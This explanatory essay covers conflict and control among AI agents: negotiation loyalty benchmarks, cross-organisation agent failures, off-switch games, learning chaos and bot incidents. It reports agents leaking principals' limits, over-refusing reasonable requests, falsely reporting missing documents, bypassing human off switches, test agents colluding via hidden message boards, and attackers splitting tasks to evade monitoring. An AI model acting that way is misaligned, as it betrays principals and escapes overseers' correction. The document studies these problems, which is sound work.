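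In Anthropic's study, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Sellers who gave these instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they set in their interviews. This seems to contradict Imas and colleagues, who found that instructions mattered a lot and that better models made little difference. But their participants wrote and tested whole strategies, whereas Anthropic's gave interviews of less than ten minutes. Anthropic also compared a very strong model with a weak one. Both results can be right if a detailed strategy changes how an agent bargains and a request to be tough mostly changes its tone.

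### Loyalty under pressure

Clear instructions have little effect if the agent abandons them under pressure from the other side. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* tests this with a benchmark of 75 conversations. In each, a principal gives the agent private facts and limits, and a counterparty probes, flatters or invents deadlines. For example, a woman asks $15,000 for her car and tells the agent not to reveal that she would take $12,000. A disloyal agent gives the buyer that figure when asked, then accepts $11,500 and remarks that the seller is eager to get rid of the car.

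The benchmark also counts it as a failure when an agent refuses a reasonable request from its own principal, such as summarising her notes. Otherwise, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. The test covered 13 models on 36 of the conversations, each with three versions of the instructions. Nine models failed in at most 20% of cases, one was in between, and three failed in 54% to 75%.

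The three worst models leaked something in only 3% of cases but wrongly refused in 67%. The nine better models leaked in 12% and wrongly refused in 14%, and their leak rate rose to 18% on conversations written later. Neither a prompt with seven rules about loyalty nor further training of smaller models solved the problem, because whatever reduced leaks tended to increase refusals.

The evidence does not establish the paper's claim that this trade-off is a structural limit, since other methods might overcome it. Language models judged the conversations, and one of the two authors works for Pine AI, which sells agents of this kind. The results also differed between releases by the same developer, so they may not hold for newer models.

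Disloyalty and conflict are different problems. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) distinguishes between agents that create value, hand it to the other side, or destroy it, for instance by delaying. An agent that leaks the seller's limit mostly hands value to the buyer, and the leak can even make a deal more likely because the buyer no longer has to guess the limit. More loyal agents could therefore get their principals better prices but reach agreement less often. Refusing too much is worse for both principals because it can prevent deals they both wanted.

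### Agents that work for different organisations

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work. It analyzes more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different principals, across 488 scenarios that included legal work, customer records, security incidents and contract negotiations. Each agent ran on its own isolated system with private documents, tools and instructions, and could reach the others only by message. The models were recent ones, including Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

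The researchers identified 20 types of failure, which they sorted into four groups:

- Discovery and delegation: an agent doesn't ask the party that has what it needs, or passes on the task incorrectly.
- Grounding: an agent acts on a wrong or outdated idea of what the others have, or the parties file records that disagree.
- Verification: an agent relies on a claim without checking it.
- Conduct: an agent breaks its principal's limits or the rules of the transaction.

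Agents often contacted nobody, even though they had a directory of the others. The biggest factor was whether the task description explicitly mentioned that another agent had the missing material. In one antitrust case, an agent reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, but it had never contacted the agent that had it. A principal who received such a statement couldn't tell whether it was an oversight or a lie without seeing the other side's logs.

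When agents passed work on, they also dropped or altered instructions, including price ceilings, limits on contract renewals and approval requirements. A principal can therefore set a sensible limit that an agent breaks two steps later without anyone intending it.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. In *The Troy Moment*, by contrast, agents usually rechecked what their teammates told them. The difference may come from access, since an agent can't easily inspect a document on someone else's system. Checking matters more when agents' interests clash, because a false claim may be deliberate. In one set of scenarios, an agent received a private memo with instructions to hide the cause of a security incident and tell a different story, while another agent held the only evidence of the truth.

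The study doesn't show how common these failures are in practice, because the researchers designed the scenarios to expose problems. About three quarters of the scenarios involved principals with shared goals, so the failures are only partly about conflict. But a false report that a document is missing, or a broken price limit, could easily start a dispute between organisations with no previous quarrel.

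A single score for the whole task can hide such failures. A deal may count as a success even though one agent disclosed confidential data to reach it. Shekkizhar and colleagues recommend evaluating each agent separately against its own principal's interests.

### Where a principal's influence ends

The study also shows that instructions can steer whether agents talk to each other at all. In the experiment with the Python program, an instruction to stop and ask if someone else was changing the code might have prevented much of the sabotage, though Anthropic didn't test this.

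No principal can foresee every such case. Imas and colleagues compare a prompt to an incomplete contract, whose gaps the agent has to fill using goals the principal can't inspect. In Project Deal, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had worked out his taste, but apparently nobody had told it he didn't need another. A vague goal can do more damage when the agent fills the gap by pushing a rival aside.

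Careful wording may not make up for a weaker agent. The employees who had Haiku could have asked for a better model if they had known they were getting worse prices.

An owner has the least influence over its rivals' choices. Suppose both firms start with neutral agents, and B's owner then switches to an aggressive one that acts as if its cost were 28. A's owner now earns 256 instead of 400. If it also switches to an aggressive agent, it earns 288, recovering 32 of the 144 it lost. Switching its agent off would leave the whole market to B. A's owner can recover the other 112 only if B's owner also changes its instructions, for instance under a binding agreement.

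## Why control of each agent does not give control of the group

An owner can't order a rival's agent to stop, but it may be able to stop its own. Even if each agent accepts correction from its owner when alone, people may not control the group. In a simple model where an agent can let a human switch it off, two agents that would each defer to a human when alone may both stop deferring when they are together.

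### One agent and one off switch

Suppose an agent is considering an action that is worth 10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The owner knows which value is correct, but the agent doesn't. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to the owner, who then either approves the action or switches the agent off.

Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the owner approves the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. An agent that wants the best result for its owner therefore chooses to defer.

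Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published this "off-switch game" in 2017. The agent defers because its owner knows more than it does, so the owner's mistakes weaken its reason to defer. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*. That is better than acting only if *e* is below 0.4, the agent's own chance of being wrong if it acts. An agent that was 95% sure of its action would defer only to an owner who was wrong less than 5% of the time.

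*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) uses a version in which the action can have any value. The agent's belief about that value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The human errs more often when little is at stake, and *β* measures how error-prone the human is. At *β* = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time. The agent defers if *μ* lies between −*σ*²/(2*β*) and *σ*²/(2*β*), so it defers more readily when it is uncertain and less readily when the human is unreliable. If *σ* and *β* are both 1, the upper limit is 0.5.

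### Two agents under one manager

In the paper's main example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each with its own agent, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent can act (launch its campaign and bypass the manager's off switch), wait for the manager to decide, or switch off and scrap the campaign for good. The agents move simultaneously and can't communicate. Both agents share the manager's goal of maximizing the firm's earnings.

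If only one campaign runs, the firm earns that campaign's value. If both run, they share a budget, and the firm earns 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The manager knows the values but makes mistakes (*β* = 1). Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other agent's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1, and each knows what the other believes.

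Each agent would defer if the other were switched off, because 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5. The table shows what each agent expects the firm to earn, with agent 1's estimate first.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

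If both agents plan to wait, agent 1 expects a slightly better result from acting (0.41 instead of 0.39). If agent 1 acts, agent 2 also prefers to act (0.10 instead of 0.03). Both acting is the only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random, yet each agent expects the firm to earn less than if both waited.

Suppose agent 2 is about to launch its campaign. If agent 1 waits, the manager can run campaign 2 alone or run both. Agent 1 expects campaign 2 to lose money, and expects that adding its own campaign would reduce the loss by 0.4 × (0.48 + 0.48), or about 0.38. The variance of that estimate is only 0.32, so the limit for deferring falls to 0.16. Agent 1 is now too confident to leave the choice to a manager who might get it wrong.

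Agrawal and colleagues prove that any number of agents that would each defer alone will also defer together if the values of their actions simply add up. Each action then contributes the same amount whatever the other agents do, so each agent decides as it would alone. The guarantee fails once the actions affect each other's value. Suppose two campaigns earn an extra 0.15 when they run together. An agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign now expects it to add 0.55 if the other one runs. This is above the limit of 0.5, so the agent acts instead of deferring.

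The paper calls the additive result "knife-edge" and reports that deference also breaks down under many other ways of combining the values. That description fits the guarantee, but particular agents may defer even when the combination is not exactly additive. With a bonus of 0.05 instead of 0.15, the same agent would expect its campaign to add 0.45 and would still defer.

### How much depends on the assumptions

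The breakdown depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always chose the best available option, waiting could never lead to a worse result than acting, whatever either agent believed. In this example, the manager wouldn't have to be perfect to prevent the breakdown. If *β* were 0.4, the manager would approve a campaign worth 1 about 92% of the time, and neither agent would respond to the other's launch by launching too.

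The agents' disagreement about the campaigns also matters. If agent 1 expected both campaigns to do equally well, it would expect no gain from adding its own campaign to the other one, and would leave that choice to the manager. Having the agents share evidence might therefore help, although an agent could exaggerate the case for its own campaign.

The order of moves can also change the result. Suppose agent 1 goes first and agent 2 sees what it does. If agent 1 waits, agent 2 narrowly prefers to wait too (0.40 against 0.39). If agent 1 acts, agent 2 acts. Agent 1 therefore waits, and the manager keeps control. But if agent 2 goes first, agent 1 will act whatever agent 2 does, so agent 2 acts too. In the original game, a promise by agent 1 to wait wouldn't be enough to keep the manager in control, because agent 1 would still gain by breaking it.

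The firm's simplest remedy is to make it impossible to launch a campaign without the manager's approval, so that the agents couldn't bypass the manager whatever they believed. This works because one firm controls both agents' access.

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, reach a more hopeful conclusion with a different model. Each of two agents can choose between two actions or ask a human to choose for it, and the agents are unsure which of two games they are playing. If each game has one action that is best for an agent whatever the other agent does, both agents ask the human when they are uncertain enough and the human is reliable enough.

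The result is less intuitive when one of the games resembles rock-paper-scissors, in which each player's best move depends on the other's. Both agents still ask the human under some conditions, but under others an agent asks less often as the human becomes more reliable. Dable-Heath and colleagues found this by calculating the equilibria of particular games, so we don't know how common the effect is. Still, better human judgement, which would help in the advertising example, doesn't reliably help in every game.

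They also model an agent that defends a computer network against an attacker. If the human is perfectly reliable and on the defender's side, any real uncertainty about the best response makes the defender ask the human. If the human chooses at random, the defender never gains by asking. The model assumes that the human sees the attacker's move before giving advice, and that the attacker doesn't know the defender can consult a human. Both assumptions favour asking. A real attacker might strike faster than anyone could answer, or flood the human with questions.

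### Groups of agents in practice

According to METR, which evaluates AI models, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The agents cooperated without permission, so the incident is evidence about controlling groups, not about conflict between goals. Anderson notes that OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without detecting it, and that they later set up another. But OpenAI had deliberately turned off some monitoring for the tests, so the incident doesn't show how well its usual controls would have worked.

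People can also use a group of agents to do harm by giving each agent a task that looks harmless. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had split a spying campaign into such tasks and given them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the campaign from the individual tasks. Anderson argues that monitoring and testing methods designed for single agents won't work for groups without changes.

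### Two principals and two off switches

The advertising agents have one manager and the same goal, but when agents have different principals, even perfect deference may not help. If the agents on the shared server both ask their companies whether to flood it, the companies face the same dilemma the agents did. Each company does better by saying yes whatever the other says, but when both say yes, each loses two hours.

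In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example with two nations whose agents respond to a threat to undersea cables. If both agents wait for their governments, each side scores 6. If both act, each scores 3. If only one acts, its side scores 4 and the other side scores 2. Each agent would wait for its government if the other agent were switched off, because waiting would then score 5 and acting 4.

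In this example, both agents waiting and both agents acting are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each agent expects the other to do. If an agent thinks its rival will wait with probability *q*, waiting is worth 2 + 4*q* and acting is worth 3 + *q*, so it should wait if *q* is above one third. The paper classes the pair as incorrigible as a group because both might act, even though both might also wait. The example is an illustration with invented scores and is not part of the paper's formal model.

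A government might also hesitate to use its off switch. Suppose both agents are acting and one government switches its own off. Its score falls from 3 to 0, and its rival's rises from 3 to 4. A government that believed its agent was making a serious mistake might still stop it, but only if it expected the mistake to do more harm than losing the contest. A government that had chosen an aggressive agent to make its rival back down would have even less reason to stop it. Governments' promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons have a similar limit, since each government can command only its own forces.

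An owner can also lose control of its agent's commitments when the agent makes a deal with another organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives an invented example. A company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to pay more than the new limit. The company can change its agent's permissions, but it can't cancel the sale by itself and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

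### People are slower than agents

Waiting for a human takes time, which the basic off-switch game leaves out. In the example at the start, deferring was worth 6 and acting was worth 2. If a rival takes some of the benefit while the agent waits, so that deferring loses 1 in value each minute, the agent has no reason to wait more than four minutes for an answer.

The number of decisions can be as much of a problem as their speed. If ten agents each ask for approval once a minute, they make 600 requests an hour. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each request can examine 120. The company could hire four more reviewers, slow the agents down, or send only the riskiest fifth of the requests to a human.

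The reviewer could also start approving everything. Reid and colleagues warn that people who oversee a fast automated process tend to trust its output too much, and that repeated requests wear down their attention. In the original example, deferring to someone who approves everything is worth 2, the same as acting without asking. The company's records would show human approval for every action even though that approval had no value.

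The report's remedies include limiting each reviewer's workload and giving reviewers the authority to stop or reverse an agent's actions. It also suggests mixing known bad requests with real ones to measure how many the reviewers catch. A marketplace could also require a delay between every agent's decision and its effect, so that no company would fall behind its rivals by consulting a human.

### Controls across organisations

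Reid and colleagues distinguish between deployments by how much governance the agents share. An organisation that runs all the agents can stop them all, but it also has to stop any helper agents they have launched, which might otherwise keep running. Organisations that join a marketplace can agree on common rules, but each still controls only its own agents. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to shut down everyone's agents or make them all carry identification.

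The report surveys possible controls but doesn't test them. Discussions with companies for the report in mid-2026 suggest that few companies deliberately connect agents yet, and that many of the counterparties their agents deal with are still people. Walmart, for example, uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are human. So there is little experience of how the controls would work between agents with clashing goals.

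One option is a shared stopping rule, such as a circuit breaker that pauses trading when a market moves too sharply. Suppose the shared server halts all jobs for two hours whenever an agent floods it, so both companies lose two more hours. If B holds back, A's company now loses two hours if A floods and one if A holds back, so A has no reason to start flooding. But if B floods, the halt happens whatever A does, and A's company loses four hours if A floods and five if A holds back. The rule can keep the agents from starting to flood, but if both are already flooding, it gives neither a reason to stop first.

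A two-hour pause for only the agent that floods would work better. If B floods, A's company would lose three hours if A holds back and four if A floods too. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever B did. For this rule to work, the server must be able to identify which agent sent the requests and stop it from returning under another name.

An agent that is already ahead might also abuse a stopping rule by triggering a general halt to keep its rivals from catching up. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the exact conditions that trigger a halt. This makes such abuse harder, but it may also make it harder for honest agents to avoid triggering a halt accidentally. On the open internet, operators of different platforms would have to halt their systems together. The report finds that they have no forum for organising this and no clear legal protection if they do it.

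Identification seems the most useful of these remedies because the others depend on it. A marketplace organiser can require every agent to have an identity that others can trace to a responsible person or company, and can require each participant to sign a record of its agents' actions. Signing makes the participant answerable for the record, though it doesn't prove that the record is true.

Outside such a marketplace, one owner can appear to be many. Reid and colleagues cite research on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88 agents. Technical standards for proving an agent's identity already exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult without a central authority, because there is no reliable way to tell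 everyone who might still accept it. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this risk, but they are less suitable for agents that run for months.

Holding owners liable for losses their agents cause could change what they want those agents to do. When A floods the server, A's company saves one hour and B's loses two, whether or not B also floods. If A's company had to compensate B's for more than half of that loss, it would do better to have its agent hold back. But B's company would have to prove who caused the loss. If it could do so only 40% of the time, A's company would pay the equivalent of 0.8 hours on average under full compensation, which is less than the hour it saves. Damages would then have to exceed 1.25 times the loss to deter A's company from flooding the server.

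Reid and colleagues argue that some responsible party has to answer for each agent, because dismissal and legal penalties don't deter the agent itself. They leave it mostly to legal scholars and regulators to decide how the law should assign liability. They also note that some harms result from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive contributor to hold responsible. For example, if a thousand agents each send a few requests and together jam a server, removing any one of them would make almost no difference.

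Even when the cause is clear, compensation requires a court or arbitrator whose decisions both sides will obey. Companies in the same marketplace can agree on one in advance, but rival states may refuse to.

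## Why the course of a conflict is hard to predict

A company that can't stop a rival's agent may still try to predict what it will do. This is easy if the rival's agent always behaves in the same way. But if both companies' agents learn, each will keep changing its strategy in response to the other. Their strategies can repeat in a cycle, move further apart or change so irregularly that nobody can forecast them for long, even when each agent learns by a simple, fixed rule.

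### Two agents that circle each other

Suppose agent A chooses a number *x* and agent B chooses a number *y*. A wants to maximize the product *xy*, and B wants to minimize it. For example, A might be searching a network for B's traffic, with positive numbers representing one half of the network and negative numbers the other. A does well when it searches the half that B is using. The only equilibrium is at *x* = 0 and *y* = 0.

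Each agent adjusts its number in the direction that helps it at the moment, without calculating this equilibrium. A small increase in *x* changes the product by *y* times as much, so A adds 0.1*y* to *x*, and for the same reason B subtracts 0.1*x* from *y*. This is called a gradient step, and most neural networks learn by some version of it.

If they start at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, B moves first, lowering *y* to −0.1. The product is now negative, so A lowers *x* to 0.99 while B lowers *y* to −0.2. Eventually *x* becomes negative too, and B then raises *y* until it is positive again. They circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps.

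The circle also gets wider. After one step, the squared distance from the equilibrium is (*x* + 0.1*y*)² + (*y* − 0.1*x*)², which is 1.01 times its previous value. The distance therefore grows by about 0.5% (a factor of √1.01) at each step. A small change in how the agents update can prevent this.

| How the agents update | Distance from equilibrium after 139 steps |
|---|---|
| Both at once | Doubles |
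| In turn, each seeing the other's last move | Stays within about 5% of where it started |
| Both at once, each using the gradient one trial step ahead | Halves |

The last method is called extra-gradient. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists it among several methods that provably reach equilibrium in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. So an observer who knew exactly what both agents wanted, but not how they took turns, couldn't predict whether they would reach equilibrium.

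An observer who did know the updating rule could forecast all three cases, even when the agents never settle. If the agents spiral outwards and the observer's estimate of their starting point is off by 1% of their distance from the centre, the forecast for a thousand steps later will still be off by only 1% of their distance at that time.

### Rock-paper-scissors and chaos

Rock-paper-scissors produces a similar chase. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026), a study of human players, describes how two players' habits can shape each other. If one plays rock too often, the other plays more paper, and the first then plays more scissors. The study suggests that if this doesn't collapse into a simple cycle, the players may come to use the three moves more equally.

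Sato, Akiyama and Farmer studied learners in a generalised version of the game in 2002. In their abstract, quoted in *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007), they report that learning can be chaotic when the game is zero-sum, and describe this as the first demonstration of chaos in learning a basic two-person game. They call this Hamiltonian chaos, in which nothing like friction brings the motion to rest. The learners' path could be simple or complex, depending on where they started.

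In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, even though the rules are fixed. An error of size *E* grows to about *E* × e^(λ*t*) after *t* rounds, where λ is the growth rate. Suppose λ is 0.1, so that errors double about every seven rounds, and an observer knows each agent's probability of playing rock to within 0.001. If the observer considers a forecast useless once the error reaches 0.1, the forecast is useful until the error has grown a hundredfold, which takes ln(100)/0.1, or about 46 rounds.

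Measuring the starting probabilities ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only ln(10)/0.1, or about 23 rounds. To forecast 460 rounds instead of 46, the observer would need to know those probabilities to about 21 decimal places. In a real dispute, a company can't see the probabilities inside a rival's agent and has to estimate them from its moves. After 1,000 rounds of steady play, an estimate based on counting moves would typically be off by about 0.015.

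*Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that learning may be chaotic even when two agents have only two moves each. Milionis and colleagues explain that if such agents adjust smoothly and their state is just two numbers, they can only settle or cycle, because paths on a flat surface can't cross. Agents that adjust in jumps can escape this limit, since a jump can pass over an earlier path. The 2017 paper also cites work from 1988 in which more sophisticated learners produced chaos, so greater sophistication doesn't guarantee more regular behaviour.

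### How common chaos is in random games

These examples could be unusual. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, tested this by generating two-player games at random, with 50 moves for each player. Each player kept a score for every move and repeated the same procedure each round:

- It reduced all its old scores by a fraction α, so a higher α meant a shorter memory.
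- It added what each move would have earned on average against the other player's current strategy.
- It chose moves with probabilities proportional to e^(β × score), so a higher β meant a stronger preference for whatever had done well.

With α at 0.1, a payoff loses half its weight in about seven rounds. At 0.01, this takes about 69.

In some games the players' strategies settled, and in others they cycled or became chaotic. They tended to settle when the players' interests were almost directly opposed and their memories were short. Chaos was common when memories were long and the players' payoffs were unrelated. In the most complex cases, a player would use a move heavily for a while and then almost abandon it, with the probability of playing it falling as low as 10⁻⁷². Total payoffs stayed fairly steady for long periods and then fluctuated violently, much as prices do in financial markets.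 If agents in a dispute behaved like this, a long calm would be weak evidence that their strategies had settled.

In the earlier example, if A and B each forget a little by shrinking their numbers by 1% before each step, their distance from the equilibrium falls by about 0.5% per step instead of growing. But forgetting can also make players settle because they hardly respond to payoffs. Once play settles, each move's score equals its payoff divided by α. If β/α is 0.5 and one of two moves always earns 1 more than the other, a player still chooses the worse move 38% of the time.

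Some chaotic behaviour can be forecast by searching the record for a past moment that resembles the present and checking what happened next. This works if the motion effectively depends on only two or three numbers. If a useful match has to be within a tenth of the range on each number, finding one takes roughly a hundred past observations when there are two numbers, but 10²⁰ when there are twenty. Galla and Farmer conjecture, but haven't proved, that some games are impossible to learn because any method of learning from past play would produce high-dimensional chaos, which depends on too many numbers to forecast this way.

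Learning was less likely to settle when there were more players. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) extended the model in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* and calculated when learning settles in very large games. If the players' payoffs are unrelated, they settle at a single resting point only if α/β is above √(e(*p* − 1)), where *p* is the number of players. This threshold is about 1.6 for two players and 4.9 for ten, so for a given β, ten players would have to forget three times as fast as two in order to settle.

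The type of unpredictability depends on how far the players' goals clash. Sanders and colleagues usually found chaos outside the stable region when the players' interests were opposed. When the players' interests were aligned, they found many possible resting points, and the starting conditions determined which one the players reached. If AI agents share most of their goals with each other, the people they act for may therefore face uncertainty like that in Chicken, over which equilibrium the drivers will reach. Some games also looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled.

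These results describe one family of learning rules and games with random payoffs. Sanders and colleagues could simulate only small cases, such as five players with four moves each, and relied on theory for larger games, because a game with ten players and ten moves each needs 100 billion payoffs. Real disputes also have structure that random games lack. For example, a buyer and a seller can usually rank most outcomes in advance. However, Galla and Farmer compared their settings with values fitted to people's behaviour in experiments, and concluded that real decisions may well take place in or near the chaotic region.

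### No rule that always reaches equilibrium

Milionis and colleagues proved that no learning rule of a broad kind leads to equilibrium in every game, so the problem isn't limited to the particular rules above. Their proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the equilibria form a closed, six-sided loop. Whichever of these rules the players follow, some starting points will lead them to cycle, to stop somewhere that isn't an equilibrium or to leave an equilibrium they had reached.

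The theorem covers rules that are deterministic and memoryless, meaning that the players' current strategies fully determine their next ones. It doesn't rule out success for rules that use chance, and Milionis and colleagues mention one that almost certainly reaches an approximate equilibrium. They also extended their result to approximate equilibria in which no player could gain more than about 0.09 by changing strategy, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. This version holds for a whole range of games, not just one special case.

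*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows that the original theorem applies less widely than it seems to. Its proof uses a demanding definition of convergence and a game with numerical coincidences that almost no other game has. In games without such coincidences, players can always converge by picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it. But they first have to find that equilibrium, and computer scientists believe that no method can do this quickly in every game.

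Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule guaranteed to reach equilibrium has this kind of problem, and that in some games even one step would be too hard to compute. Researchers have looked for a practical rule for seven decades without finding one, but the conjecture remains unproven. If it is true, agents can't rely on a general procedure to lead them to equilibrium from any starting point. A proof still wouldn't establish how often agents fail to reach equilibrium in the games they play, and those that fail may fall into a cycle that is easy to predict.

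### When behaviour is easier to predict

Simple learning does settle in several classes of game. Biggar and colleagues list two-player zero-sum games, two-player games in which one player has only two moves, and potential games, though in each class settling depends on the learning rule. In a potential game, a single quantity rises whenever any player improves its own result. The shared server is a potential game. An agent there always saves its company an hour by switching from holding back to flooding, so the quantity is the number of agents that flood. If the agents switch one at a time, both are flooding after at most two changes. The conflict is therefore predictable, even though it ends in the worst joint outcome.

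*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) gives a more hopeful account of games with many players. It studies agents that sometimes repeat their last move and otherwise choose the best response to the others' moves. Such agents are certain to reach an equilibrium eventually if, from any combination of moves, some series of best responses leads to one. Nearly all games with many players compared with the number of moves available to each meet this condition, provided they have an equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random.

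Sanders and colleagues found instead that adding players makes settling less likely, but they studied games with many moves and learners that shift their probabilities gradually. The agents in the more hopeful result switch moves abruptly at random times, which lets them escape a cycle. They may still need a very long time to settle. Twenty agents with two moves each have 1,048,576 possible combinations of moves, and when they stop and which equilibrium they reach depend on chance. They cannot settle in rock-paper-scissors, because it has no equilibrium in which each player keeps to one move.

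Averages can be predictable even when the path isn't. In the example with *x* and *y*, suppose the agents update in turn, starting from *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. Over 1,000 steps, *y* swings between roughly −1 and 1 about 16 times. But A adds 0.1*y* to *x* at every step, and *x* never moves more than about 2 from where it started. The values of *y* therefore can't add up to more than about 20 in either direction, so their average is within about 0.02 of zero.

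Milionis and colleagues cite proofs that the average behaviour of regret-minimising agents, like those in Kolumbus and Nisan's study, can converge even while their moves are chaotic. But the average converges to a set of outcomes, which may be large. In Chicken, the set contains all three equilibria and every mixture of them, so knowing that the average will end up in the set isn't enough to predict how often the drivers will crash.

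An average is most useful when the losses from single events are small and add up. For example, a company whose agent competes for server time every night can plan around its average delay. A government whose systems face a rival's in a crisis can't rely on the average outcome of many crises if the first one could end in a nuclear strike.

### Agents that choose alike

The agents in these models follow a formula, whereas agents built on language models read about what has happened and reason in words. Neither the theorems nor the simulations of random games involved language models, so λ and the stability limits may not apply to them. Experiments with language-model agents have so far produced more evidence about how similar the agents are than about how they learn from one another over many rounds.

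Anthropic describes its agents as "low variance" because they often act alike where people would differ. When it asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several in different runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When it told a group of agents to build something impressive, over half chose either a program that renders images by simulating light or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could have talked to each other and divided up the work, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

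Similarity between agents makes any single agent easier to predict, because a company that knows which model its rival uses could rehearse a negotiation with its own copy. The rehearsal will be less accurate if the rival has given its agent different instructions or information. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more for this reason. Copies of a model can also disagree with one another, as they often did in Jensen and colleagues' tests of nuclear advice.

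Similarity between agents can make a group's total harder to predict. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 10% chance of flooding a server on a given night. If they choose independently, about 10 will flood it, and more than 20 will do so less than one night in a thousand. If they all make the same choice, the average is still 10, but each night either none of them or all 100 flood the server. Even a correlation of 0.1 between any two agents' choices raises the standard deviation from 3 agents to about 10.

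An operator who tested agents one at a time would measure the 10% correctly and could still build a server that fails one night in ten. To find the correlation, the operator would have to run many agents together under the same conditions. Even then, the correlation could change if several owners upgraded to the same new model.

### Two pricing programs

Automated systems much simpler than today's agents have already behaved in ways their owners didn't expect. In 2011, someone in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new ones cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen recorded the prices over the following days and worked out the rules that set them (*Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011).

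Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. A few hours later, the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they doubled roughly every three days. If the second seller's price had started at an ordinary level of about $135, it would have passed $20 million in just over seven weeks.

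The first seller presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen suspected that the second didn't own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in, which would explain the large markup. Each rule makes sense on its own, but together they raise prices whenever the second seller's markup is more than about 0.17%, the amount needed to cancel the first seller's discount.

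The programs were not chaotic. On the day Eisen recognised the pattern, the higher price reached $3,536,675.57. Multiplying this by 1.268429 eight times gives the peak price of $23,698,655.93 to within about $50. Eisen could forecast the rise because he had seen both prices change, whereas each seller knew only its own rule and apparently wasn't watching. But he couldn't forecast when a person would step in. On 19 April, the first seller's price fell to $106.23, and the second program followed it to $134.97.

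### Reversals on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editing programs, known as bots, also reacted to one another without much supervision. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) found that bots often undid each other's edits between 2001 and 2010, and that some of these "fights" went on for years, even though the bots were simple programs that all supported the same encyclopedia.

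Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker replied that most of the reversals were routine maintenance. Maintenance and conflict look the same in a count of reversals. Suppose editors rename an article and a bot updates the links to it. If the editors later change the name back, another bot restores the old links. The record shows one bot undoing another's work, but both bots did what their owners wanted, and neither owner would have been better off if the other's bot had stopped.

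Two bots with incompatible spelling rules could leave a very similar record. Their conflict would be real, but it would be predictable because each bot would make the same correction every time it visited the page. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to find out what each bot was meant to do. The same difficulty will arise with the logs of AI agents, and it may be worse if an agent's purpose is written in a private instruction instead of a public description.

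### The flash crash

The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 involved many more programs, and even the investigators who had the trading records have disagreed about parts of it. Staff of the two main US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, gave their account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to MarketWatch's summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), share prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m., a large investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts (bets on the future level of the market) worth about $4.1 billion.

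The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast automated traders bought many of the contracts and soon began to sell them on, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the company's program sold faster.

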